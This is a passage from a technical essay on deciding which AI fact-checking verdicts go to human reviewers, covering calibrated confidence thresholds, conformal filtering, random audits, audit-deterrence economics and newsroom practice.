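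These results are only weak evidence against ranking by advantage, because the error model never estimated the reviewer's strengths. The main comparison assumed a perfect reviewer, and the simulated reviewers made mistakes at random. Each reviewer was therefore equally good on easy and hard days, which is the case where Jitkrittum and colleagues expect confidence to do well.

At ten other river stations, the forecasts were wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A separate check flagged every day at every station as unlike the training data and sent them all to review. This policy used exactly one review-unit a day, the lowest total of any policy at eight stations, assuming perfect reviewers with unlimited time. Chow's rule reviewed only 8% to 36% of days and never had the lowest total. Always reviewing is a sensible fallback in a new setting, such as a fact-checking model's first month in another language,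 but it takes a lot of staff. With the share of days reviewed fixed at 10%, 30% or 50%, the learned ranking did about as well as Chow's, and no method was consistently best.

### Spending a fixed number of reviews

Most organizations can't do every review that would save more than it costs. Yu and colleagues show that if all reviews take equally long, the best use of a limited number is to review the claims with the largest expected savings, stopping early if no remaining review is expected to save money. The choice is harder when reviews differ in length. Suppose a researcher has eight hours. Reviewing one claim takes five hours and would save $600, while reviewing each of two others takes four hours and would save $400. The first review saves the most per hour, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together would save $800.

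Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also consider whether the reviewer can fix the error. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily someone could correct the error and by how serious it is, then divide by the cost of review. A wrong number that a reviewer can replace from the cited table would rank above a more suspicious answer that overstates a study's scope and has no obvious correction.

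They compared ranking by review value with ranking by risk alone on 720 answers about company finances and scientific claims, half of them wrong. When 20% of the answers could be reviewed, the two methods caught almost the same number of wrong answers. Risk ranking left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and review-value ranking left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. But review-value ranking led to about 102 repairs and risk ranking to about 43, which left 71.6% and 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, respectively.

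The size of that gap depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. Park and colleagues built the repairability scores into the benchmark without measuring what human reviewers could fix, giving wrong numbers a score of 1.00 and overstated scope 0.09. They used separate rules to determine which errors counted as repaired, but those rules also treated every wrong number as fixable and no overstated scope as fixable. Raising the two components of each repairability score by 0.2 reversed the result, to 88.8% for review value against 88.1%, although review value still did better in most tests with random changes.

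Selecting by review value also left more of the serious errors in place, and at 20% capacity no overstated scopes were reviewed. That would be bad in fact-checking. The panel that called the mask claim "refuted" made a scope error by ignoring the qualification about lung patients. An editor who notices such an error can withhold the verdict without knowing the right one, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. The general idea is still sound if "repair" includes withdrawing a bad verdict.

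The same amount of human review can cover more claims if reviewers check only part of each one. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied 3,408 conference papers, each scored by a language model on ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human judgment is most useful on aspects that matter to the overall score and where the model's scores can't predict what the human would say. With one model, adding human judgments on three aspects predicted the reviewers' overall scores with an average error of 0.475 points, about the same as adding them on all ten (0.481). Targeting the aspects where the model and the humans would differ most worked less well. Some of those differences may be predictable, and if a model always scores a point too high, someone can subtract the point without asking a reviewer. The human judgments came from a language model's reading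 of old reviews, so live reviewers might not do as well.

When claims arrive continuously, each review also delays the claims behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of escalating. Suppose reviewers are never wrong, a review costs $40 and an error costs $400. A claim should then be escalated if its chance of error is above 10%. If there is a backlog and escalating one more claim adds $20 in delay costs for the others, the threshold rises to 15%.

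The system built by Saketos and colleagues learns the model's accuracy while it operates, but it gets feedback only on verdicts that a reviewer checks. If verdicts at some confidence level are right 70% of the time, the first three reviewed will all be right about a third of the time. A system that concluded from those three that the model is always right at that level would accept every later verdict without review and never correct its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the results so far, so claims keep going to review until there is enough evidence to stop. They also assume that the expert reviewers are always right, so the method can't detect when a reviewer is less accurate than the model.

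### What a small trial could supply

All these rules are hard to apply in practice because few organizations know how accurate their reviewers are, let alone how that accuracy varies by claim. Editors rarely have someone recheck a finished fact-check against an independent answer, and staff may not welcome being scored. An organization that misjudges the next checker's advantage could also send claims to the wrong person.

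Escalating the most doubtful claims doesn't avoid the problem, however, because it in effect assumes that the reviewer is equally good at everything. A rough measurement of the reviewer's strengths is likely to be better than that assumption. If the trial shows no pattern in those strengths, the pipeline can go back to escalating the claims with the lowest confidence, and only the effort of running the trial is lost.

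In a useful trial, reviewers would check claims that the model is unsure of, since the break-even condition depends on those, and they would not see the model's verdict. Researchers would record both verdicts, the topic and the time taken for each claim. The correct answers have to come from a separate source, such as a panel with plenty of time, or claims with planted errors like those in the *DeepFact* experiment. Reviewers should work at their normal pace, because their accuracy without deadlines is a poor guide to their accuracy under normal conditions.

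With 100 claims, the results would be rough. Suppose both checkers are right on 60, only the reviewer on 20, only the model on 10 and neither on 10. The reviewer leads by ten points, but the 95% margin of error is about 11 points, so the true difference could be zero. With 400 claims in the same proportions, the margin is about five points. Those 400 reviews would cost $16,000 at $40 each, not counting the cost of establishing the right answers.

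Large differences between topics take fewer claims to detect. If reviewers are right on 45 of 50 political claims and the model on 30, the reviewers lead by 30 points, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points, which is enough to justify escalating political claims first. A trial of a few hundred claims could support two or three such rules and an estimate of how long each kind of review takes. It would be too small to train a system to predict the reviewer's advantage on each claim. The organization would also need to keep checking a small sample of both checkers' work, because the figures would go out of date whenever it changed its model.

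## Setting the threshold from a tolerated error rate

A few hundred claims with known answers are enough to set a threshold, though too few to teach a system each reviewer's strengths. The publisher first chooses the error rate it will tolerate, say 10% of the verdicts it accepts without further checking. It then uses those claims to find the lowest confidence level at which the pipeline can accept verdicts without risking a higher error rate. Claims below that level go to the next tier.

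The usual alternative is to pick a confidence level that sounds safe, such as 90%. Xu's panel was 96% confident about the mask claim, so a confidence score means little until someone compares it with results. Using labelled claims to set the threshold allows that comparison. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, and if they rank claims badly, the pipeline accepts fewer verdicts but stays within the target error rate. A publisher can also announce an error rate and be held to it. This is harder with an estimate of the damage a wrong verdict would cause.

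### From labels to a threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. An error there is a disagreement with the human majority, but the arithmetic works for any verdict that people have labelled. For fact-checking, the steps would be:

1. Run the checker on a calibration set of claims that people have already labelled, and record each verdict and its confidence.
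2. Start with a strict threshold. Count the verdicts that pass it and how many of them disagree with the labels.
3. Find the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 10% of the time. This is an upper bound with 90% assurance.
4. If the bound is within the target, loosen the threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Here is the procedure on 500 labelled claims with a 10% target (the counts are invented):

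| Confidence at least | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6% |
| 95% | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 7% |
| 90% | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 8% |
| 85% | 260 | 18 | 6.9% | 9% |
| 80% | 310 | 27 | 8.7% | 11% |

The last row fails, so the threshold is 85% and coverage is 52%. An editor who looked only at the observed error rate would have accepted the last row too, even though a checker with a true error rate of 11% would produce an observed rate that low about one time in ten.

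Testing the five thresholds in a fixed order keeps the chance of accepting any whose true error rate is above the target to at most 10%. The first such threshold in the sequence has at most a 10% chance of passing, and if it fails, testing stops. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that this limit holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens.

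The bound is easiest to see when there are no errors. If the true error rate is 10%, the chance of 22 correct verdicts in a row is 0.9²², or 9.8%. So 22 accepted verdicts without an error are enough to conclude, with 90% confidence, that the rate is under 10%. A 1% target requires 230. A checker with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the target, would produce 230 correct verdicts in a row only about 32% of the time. At $40 a label, those 230 would cost $9,200, and the calibration set also needs labels for claims below the threshold.

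For the 10% target, one error raises the requirement from 22 verdicts to 38, and two raise it to 52. If the strictest threshold accepts 22 verdicts, a single confident mistake among them therefore stops the test with nothing certified, even if the next 200 verdicts are all right. It's safer to start at a threshold that accepts about 100 verdicts, where up to five errors are tolerable, as long as someone picks the starting point before looking at the labels.

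### Several checkers, one target

In a cascade, Jung and colleagues calibrate the first checker on the whole set, the second on the claims that the first escalated, and so on. They also divide the 10% chance of failure among the checkers. With three checkers, each threshold has at most a 3.3% chance of being too loose, so the chance that any of them is too loose is at most 10%. If every checker stays within the target error rate, so does the cascade, because its error rate is a weighted average of theirs. But each checker then needs 33 error-free verdicts instead of 22, and for the later checkers these have to come from fewer and harder claims.

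Jung and colleagues get the confidence score from "simulated annotators". They show the model a few examples labelled by one person and ask for its verdict, then repeat this with examples from four other people. They average the five sets of probabilities to get the verdict and its confidence, which is low when the simulated people disagree. For GPT-4 judging summaries, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 20 percentage points to 4. Examples with random labels cut the gap to 8 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on imitating anyone. It seems to come from asking several times with different prompts.

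The results are dated, since the judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers set a target of 90% agreement on pairs of summaries and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The calibrated cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs, almost exactly the rate they had specified, and decided 55.7% of the comparisons. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in 42.0% of runs, and the same rule applied to the cascade never met it.

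The naive rule's 42.0% success rate looks too high, given that the rule accepted 89.6% of the comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4 disagrees with people on at least 21% of summaries from the same dataset, or about 212 in 1,000. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the rule would reject 104. Even if all of those were errors, 108 errors would remain among the 896 accepted, an error rate of 12%. On chatbot replies, with an 85% target, the naive rule succeeded in 0.1% of runs and the calibrated cascade in 91.0%.

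On the chatbot replies, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one simulated annotator, it cost a third less than GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

### When there are many options

A claim has only a few possible verdicts, but other steps in a pipeline can have more options, such as deciding which of 20 past fact-checks matches a new claim. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had models pick the text that people liked best out of 5, 10 or 20. The probabilities add up to 100%, so each option's share shrinks as the list grows. A longer list also contains more options that are nearly as good as the best one, and one of them can score highest by chance. When a 72-billion-parameter model chose among five summaries, tightening the threshold lowered agreement in 14% of the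 threshold pairs compared. With 20 summaries the figure was 34%, and a meaningless score would give about 50%.

Their repair first uses the calibration set to find how long a shortlist must be to include the human favorite at least 90% of the time. It then measures the gap between the model's pick and the runner-up on the shortlist, and sets a threshold on that gap with the same binomial test. If the pick is right at least 90% of the time when the favorite is on the shortlist, overall agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This bound assumes that the favorite is missing from the shortlist no more often in accepted cases than in the rest. Li and colleagues checked this assumption on their data but cannot prove it in general.

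With ten summaries and an 81% target, two-stage cascades met the target in 91% to 94% of runs and covered 74% to 81% of cases. Single-stage cascades met it in only 64% to 68% of runs. The strongest model decided fewer than 30% of the covered cases in every three-model cascade.

A badly ordered score should reduce a sequential test's coverage, not its validity, so it isn't clear why the single-stage versions missed the target so often. The two-stage results for single models are surprisingly good. The largest model agreed with people on 58% of summary choices when it had to answer every time. With two stages, it accepted 70% of cases and agreed with people on 89% of those, which is 62% of all cases. Choosing which answers to accept can't increase the number that agree with people, so either the second stage also changed some of the picks or the two figures aren't comparable.

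### True-or-false verdicts

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the binomial bound to a task closer to fact-checking. A model first judges from memory whether an answer to a factual question is right. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it reads three web results and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the case is meant to go to a person. The method sets both thresholds from labelled examples. For an 8-billion-parameter judge with a tolerated error rate of 20%, adding the web search raised coverage on one dataset from 7% to 82%.

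Few publishers would tolerate a 20% error rate. With a 10% target, the same judge covered 87% and 63% of two datasets but only 2% and 4% of the other two. With a 5% target, it covered 12% of one dataset and almost none of the other three. Coverage also fell when fewer labeled examples were available for calibration. On one of the harder datasets, with a 15% target, it dropped from 49% with 1,000 examples to 25% with 200.

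The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the proof covers two thresholds fixed in advance. In practice, the method tries every pair and keeps the one that accepts the most, which makes it more likely that the chosen pair met the target by luck. Testing in order avoids this problem. With 1,000 examples, there can be a million pairs. For a 10% target at the paper's 95% assurance, correcting for all of them would raise the number of error-free verdicts needed from 29 to 160. Badshah and colleagues also offer a corrected version. In their main tests, the average error rate stayed within every target, but an average doesn't show whether 95% of the individual runs did.

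They also repeated the searches about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but the old thresholds still kept errors within the target. This is encouraging for stable facts, but it is weaker evidence that the thresholds would hold for news, where the right answer can change within hours.

Some targets are out of reach without heavy escalation, however good the confidence score. Suppose a checker is wrong on 240 of 1,000 claims and the target is 10%. Even if every claim it passed on were an error, it would have to pass on 156 to leave 84 errors among 844 verdicts. Kotte gives the general minimum:

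share passed on ≥ (overall error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target).

The 9-billion-parameter model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested was wrong on 38% of its AVeriTeC claims, so it would have to escalate at least 31% of them to bring the error rate on the rest down to 10%. Real scores don't identify errors perfectly, so the actual share would be higher. An organization can calculate this minimum from a small labelled sample before it puts work into setting a threshold.

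### Dropping claims from a text

A checker can accept some claims in a chatbot's answer or a draft article and hold back the rest. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a way to choose the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit future errors without assuming anything about how the model works.

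A model splits each calibration text into claims and scores them, and people label each claim as correct or false. For each text, the procedure then finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If the highest-scoring false claim got 0.6, the cut-off is just above 0.6. With 50 texts and a target of 80%, the procedure takes the 41st lowest of the 50 cut-offs. The cut-off needed for a new text of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the old ones, so the chosen cut-off is high enough with a probability of at least 41/51, or just over 80%. The system then removes every claim in the new text that scores below the chosen cut-off.

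With GPT-4, this raised the share of short biographies without a false claim from under a third to about 80%, but removed roughly half the claims. From a biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed the birth date and some award nominations but kept the account of his career. A verification pipeline could send the removed claims to a search instead of deleting them. The evidence came from only 50 texts per dataset, and the share of fully correct texts had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits. The 80% is an average over many possible calibration sets, so the share can be much lower with any one set. Jung and colleagues' method limits the chance of such a shortfall.

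Later versions change what the filter guarantees. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct, which matters when one step of an argument depends on another. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) adds a guarantee within each predefined group of texts. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, limits the average share of false claims instead of the chance that a text contains any false claim. If one claim in ten is false, Mohri and Hashimoto count the whole text as a failure, while *IntroConformal* counts it as 10% wrong. The looser standard suits a pipeline that handles claims separately, but a newsroom that must retract a whole article over one error would want the stricter one.

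Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that an empty text contains no false claims and so counts as a success. At strict targets, the filter often left little or nothing useful. They also found that small models trained to tell whether a passage supports a claim scored claims as well as much larger language models did, using far less computation. That would reduce the computation needed for the first tier, provided the pipeline already has the right passage.

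### What the guarantee covers

Jung and colleagues' procedure guarantees with 90% confidence that, for future claims like those in the calibration set, accepted verdicts will disagree with human labels no more often than the target rate.

A checker's rate of disagreement with the labels can differ from its true error rate because the labels can be wrong. If 9% of the labels were wrong, as with the *DeepFact* experts who ruled on disputes, a certified 10% disagreement rate could mean a true error rate as high as 19%, since the checker can agree with a wrong label.

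A low average error rate can also include a high error rate on hard claims. Suppose a checker is wrong on 1% of 900 routine claims and 60% of 100 difficult ones. Its overall error rate is 6.9%, so a 10% target allows it to decide all 1,000, including the 100 on which it is usually wrong. The cost rule would send those 100 to a person if the confidence scores reflected the checker's high error rate on them. A publisher using a tolerated error rate should therefore also check the error rate among verdicts just above the threshold. In the table above, lowering the threshold from 90% to 85% confidence added 60 verdicts, of which seven (nearly 12%) were wrong, although the error rate for the whole group was 6.9%.

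Because of the same averaging, one topic's error rate can exceed the limit while the overall rate stays within it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that, with a single threshold, at least one group exceeded the error limit in 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. The guarantee also doesn't cover new kinds of claim, or claims written to get past the checker. A publisher can set separate thresholds for health and politics, or for "supported" and "refuted" verdicts, but each threshold needs its own labelled claims. Ten topics with a 1% target would need at least 2,300 accepted verdicts in total, with no errors.

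## Checking everything, or checking at random

A threshold set from past claims stays reliable only while new claims resemble the old ones. If the claims change, more wrong verdicts may get through, and the people running the pipeline are unlikely to notice because they never recheck accepted verdicts. Any gate based on a score lets through an unknown number of errors, because some wrong verdicts come with high confidence, as the mask verdict did at 96%.

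*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), which tests ways of repairing and auditing confidence scores, reports a large group of such errors. An automated search for badly scored groups among one model's answers found a group of 510 with an average confidence of 92%, of which only six were right. Nearly all were about 1,024 tokens long, probably because the model had hit its output limit before finishing. That fault is easy to fix, but finding it required having the correct answers for confident outputs as well as doubtful ones.

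A publisher that distrusts gates can check every claim in depth, or ignore the scores and pick claims for deep checks at random.

### A person on every story

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests possible headlines and search terms, among other things, for about 200 new articles a day. Trattner (2026) reports in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that a second model checks each suggestion. In October, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. Even when it approves a suggestion, a journalist still checks it, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

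Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organizations how much time the human check takes. None had measured it. The most detailed estimates came from an editor at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, and AI writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it in anywhere from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and an editor's check takes another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take three to five minutes. About one version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point and almost never for an invented fact. By these estimates, checking takes at most about 80 minutes a day, or 40 minutes for each version that needs a fix.

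These are one editor's guesses, and Trattner discloses that Bergens Tidende and VG's owner help fund his research center. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake published this way, but it would hear only about mistakes that somebody noticed. The low effort also depends on who does the checking, as Trattner points out. A reporter who has just written a story already knows what the summary should say, while a fact-checker has to research a stranger's claim. If filtering cut Full Fact's daily 300,000 sentences to 30,000, checking each for four minutes would take 2,000 hours. Having people review everything therefore suits a publisher checking its own output much better than one checking everybody else's.

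Even there, reviewers who are asked to check everything can end up skimming. If nine summaries in ten are fine, a reviewer who approves them all without reading is right nine times in ten, and as the model improves, careful reading finds fewer errors. Reviewers may also trust a machine's verdict too readily. A check that takes a few seconds could be an expert's quick recognition or no real check at all, and time estimates don't distinguish the two. The Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* observes that newsroom AI policies emphasize supervision but rarely explain how to do it. One way to test reviewers is to plant known errors and count how many they catch, much as *DeepFact* did with its experts.

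### Letting an agent go first

Software might be able to check everything in depth, even if people can't. Mike Caulfield, a digital-literacy researcher who builds fact-checking tools, ran his agent overnight on 82 new photos from X, some authentic and others fake or misleadingly labelled. By morning it had written a check of every photo (Caulfield, 2026, *Manual fact-checking is over*).

One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game together as children in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, but the Xbox edition didn't reach North American stores until June 2005. Many of the other checks relied on older fact-checks of the same photo or a variation of it. The agent couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI image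 generators add, so Caulfield checked a couple of pictures for it by hand, which took about 30 seconds.

Caulfield's judgment of the run goes well beyond these results. He calls the checks brilliant and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process, though he also says the output still needs human validation. He went through all 82 checks, but he doesn't report how many were wrong or what they cost, and nobody else graded them. Even if all 82 were right, the agent's true error rate could be as high as 3.6%.

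The checks don't have to be brilliant to justify sending every claim to an agent, though, because they cost so little. Even if each check cost $3.20, which is what *FactReview*'s system spent on a whole research paper, a single $400 error that a gate lets through could wipe out the savings from skipping 125 checks. Human review is still scarce. Spending an hour validating each of Caulfield's 82 checks would fill two working weeks, so somebody has to choose which ones to review.

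### What only a random sample reveals

A pipeline that sends only doubtful verdicts to people collects no corrections to the rest. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, treat this as a case of verification bias, a problem statisticians described in 1983. When a score determines which outputs people check, the error rate among those outputs may be very different from the rate among the rest.

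Suppose a pipeline accepts 10,000 verdicts, and an auditor checks 200 of them and finds four wrong. If the auditor drew the 200 at random, every accepted verdict had the same chance of selection, so the sample's 2% error rate is a fair estimate for the whole group. That would mean about 200 wrong verdicts in all. The sample would not support this estimate if the auditor had picked the 200 because readers complained about them, since the other 9,800 could then contain any number of errors.

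An estimate based on four errors is rough. The 95% confidence interval is 0.55% to 5.0%, or about 55 to 500 wrong verdicts. Auditing 800 and finding 16 errors would narrow it to about 1.1% to 3.2%. At $40 an audit, the smaller sample costs $8,000 and the larger one $32,000.

Most of that money is spent checking verdicts that are right or harmless, which is the main objection to random audits. Audits are useful for informing decisions, but they aren't worth the money as a way of fixing errors, since $8,000 corrects four mistakes that would have cost $1,600 in total. At $400 a mistake, the errors among the accepted verdicts in this example cost between $22,000 and $200,000, and the publisher couldn't estimate even that range without an audit.

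The estimate also helps decide whether to check everything. Having people review all 10,000 verdicts would cost $400,000 and prevent about $80,000 of damage at best. If each mistake cost $4,000 instead, a full review could prevent $800,000 of damage, but only if the reviewers were nearly perfect. Reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time and replace the pipeline's verdicts with their own would turn 200 errors into 500.

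Auditors' mistakes distort the estimate too. If the true error rate is 2%, an auditor who misjudges 5% of verdicts will object to about 14 of the 200, and only about four of those objections will be right. A second person should therefore re-examine every objection before anyone moves the threshold.

Fraud rates can differ greatly between the claims an insurer flags and those it thinks are clean. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, studied car-insurance claims at a large European insurer. Staff had referred 857 suspicious claims to investigators, who found established or suspected fraud in 673, or 79%. Among about 1,000 claims drawn at random from those the insurer thought clean, 55 still showed some sign of fraud.

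A very small random sample can make data look more reliable than it is. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a review of data taken from clinical-trial documents. Human reviewers confirmed the model's decision on 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and on all 24 items drawn at random from the rest. Finding no errors in 24 items is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 12%, about the same as the rate among the low-confidence items.

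Confidence scores can make estimates from a random sample slightly more accurate. Choi and colleagues divide outputs into bands by confidence, sample at random within each band, and weight the results by the bands' sizes. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated. In simulated audits of a model that was right on 80.5% of exam questions, 200 labels gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when they were divided among the bands in proportion to size. A plain random sample would have given an error of about 2.8 points. Giving every band the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6 points.

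Using a second model as the auditor seldom saves human work, because people still have to label enough claims to measure that model's mistakes. In the exam test, only six of 56 model pairings required fewer human labels than direct auditing, even under idealized assumptions.

### Audits as a deterrent

Economists have mostly studied audits for a different reason, to stop people from lying. The standard theory, costly state verification, goes back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In one version, an investor puts money into a firm, and only the firm can see its profit unless someone pays for an audit.

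When there is no audit, the firm's payment to the investor must be a fixed sum. If the payment varied with reported profit, the firm would always report the profit that required the smallest payment. Townsend shows that, if each report must be either always audited or never audited, the best contract looks like a loan. The firm pays the fixed sum in good years. If its profit falls below a cutoff, it submits to an audit and pays less. A firm gains nothing by overstating its profit, so auditing only low reports saves money.

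Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. If every low report triggers an audit, a firm that lies is certain to be caught and ends up with nothing, which is far worse than if it had been honest. The investor could therefore save money by skipping a few audits without making lying worthwhile. Townsend concedes that this weakens the result about cutoffs. Dionne and colleagues credit Mookherjee and Png with showing in 1989 that random auditing beats fixed rules more generally.

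Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, analyze a tax collector who sees how much people pay up front but not how much they have. If an efficient scheme has no random audits, it always has a single cutoff, and the collector audits everyone who pays less than that and no one who pays more. In every other efficient scheme, the collector audits some people at random, and paying more never makes an audit more likely.

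The minimum audit rate follows from what a liar stands to gain and lose. Suppose a source gains *G* if a false claim gets through and pays a penalty *P* if an audit catches it. With an audit probability of *a*, the expected gain from lying is

(1 − *a*) × *G* − *a* × *P*.

Lying stops paying when this is zero or less, which happens when

*a* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*).

If the penalty for lying is nine times the gain, auditing 10% of claims is enough to deter it. If the penalty only equals the gain, 50% of claims need an audit, and with no penalty, all of them do. The formula assumes that sources care only about the average outcome and that audits always expose a lie. If audits expose only 80% of lies, the 10% rate rises to 12.5%.

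The condition is useful for freelancers, paid contributors and partner organizations, who could lose a contract or a reputation. It is much less useful against an anonymous account whose owner can open another one in a minute. The threat of an audit also does not prevent honest mistakes, which are probably most of a verification pipeline's errors. Audits are mainly useful for measuring those mistakes.

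Deterrence is also hard to keep up, because successful audits stop finding anything and start to look like a waste. Dionne and colleagues prove that the best policy can include investigations that cost more than they are expected to recover, because they discourage other fraud. They therefore advise against running an investigation unit as a profit center. A newsroom that rewarded its auditors for each error found would create a similar problem, because the auditors would have a reason to check claims that looked wrong instead of the random sample.

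### A threshold plus spot checks

Most insurers nevertheless use thresholds, auditing claims that show certain warning signs and paying the rest. Dionne and colleagues reconcile this with the theory by pointing out that claimants can't fully control those signs, so audits under a fixed rule still look random to them, at least until they learn to avoid the signs. In the researchers' calibration, the best threshold audits about 9% of claims and catches 67% of the fraudulent ones. The insurer would still pay the other third of fraudulent claims, and could only track them reliably by checking a random sample of the claims it accepts.

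The usual compromise is to keep the threshold and add such a sample. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn it into a procedure that limits the share of all errors that escape an audit:

1. Audit every verdict whose confidence is below the threshold.
2. Audit each of the others with a small probability, such as 5%.
3. If a spot check finds an error, count it as 20 errors, because on average only one in 20 gets a spot check. Raise the threshold by a correspondingly large amount.
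4. If an audit below the threshold finds an error, lower the threshold slightly.

With a 10% limit, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold lowers it. The increases and decreases balance when about one error in ten goes unaudited.

Unlike the calibrated thresholds in the previous section, this procedure doesn't require new claims to resemble old ones, but it does assume that auditors are always right. With 5% spot checks and a step size of 0.01, it also needs about 12,000 expected errors before it can guarantee that the share of errors that escape is within one percentage point of the target. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, which is when a publisher is most tempted to rely on a gate.

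The spot checks can also favor claims where a mistake would do more harm. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, reach a related design for an auditor who can examine only a fixed number of people, using a cutoff to decide who enters a pool for random audits. In fact-checking, a publisher could split its 200 audits equally between 1,000 accepted health claims and 9,000 others (the numbers are invented):

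| Accepted verdicts | Number | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1,000 | 100 | 3 | 30 |
| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 4 | 120 |

Each health error stands for ten and the other error for 90, so the estimated error rate is 1.2%. Dividing the four errors by the 200 audits would give 2%, which is too high because health claims were more likely to be audited. If a wrong health verdict costs $4,000 and any other $400, health accounts for $120,000 of the estimated $156,000 in damage, so that group is worth measuring more closely. The tradeoff is a less precise estimate for the other 9,000 claims, where the figure of 90 is based on a single error and the true number could be nearly 500. The publisher can shift more audits toward health, but it should keep auditing some of the other claims so that it can tell if their error rate rises.

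## Do confidence signals find the errors?

A publisher needs few random checks if wrong verdicts usually come with low confidence, and many if they don't. People who favor escalating low-confidence verdicts and people who favor random checks disagree mainly about how often errors come with low confidence. The evidence doesn't support a general answer, because the same confidence signal can find errors well on one set of questions and fail on another.

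### Wrong numbers and wrong order

Suppose two checkers each give 100 verdicts and get 20 wrong. Each states 99% confidence in 80 of its verdicts and 90% in the other 20.

| Checker | Wrong among the 80 verdicts at 99% | Wrong among the 20 verdicts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 4 |

In the first section's example, where an error costs $400 and the threshold is a 15% chance of error, the pipeline would accept every verdict from either checker and lose $8,000.

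The first checker's confidence numbers are far too high, but its errors cluster where its confidence is lower. Past results would show that its verdicts are correct 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, and 40% of the time when it reports 90%. With these corrected figures, the 20 doubtful verdicts go to a person at $60 each, including the expected cost of the person's own mistakes, and the total expected cost falls to $4,400.

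The second checker is wrong on one verdict in five at both confidence levels. Recalibration changes both scores to 80%, which is accurate but doesn't help the publisher choose which verdicts to check. The publisher can send all 100 verdicts to a person for $6,000 or send none. Learning the true error rate still saves $2,000, but relabelling can't separate errors from correct verdicts with the same score.

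### When a model checks its own answers

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (May 2026) tested how well models rank their own answers. Five small open models answered hard science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, which offers common misconceptions as wrong answers. Each model chose the option with the highest average likelihood per token, then scored it with P(True), the self-check described earlier. The study compared this self-check with the average likelihood and with the summed likelihood of the option's tokens.

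The table gives each signal's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Science: average | Science: self-check | Science: summed | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: self-check | Misconceptions: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
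| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

On science questions, the self-check clearly beat average likelihood for the first three models. On misconceptions, it clearly did so only for Qwen 7B. Summed likelihood, which needs no second call to the model, did better than the self-check on misconceptions for all five models.

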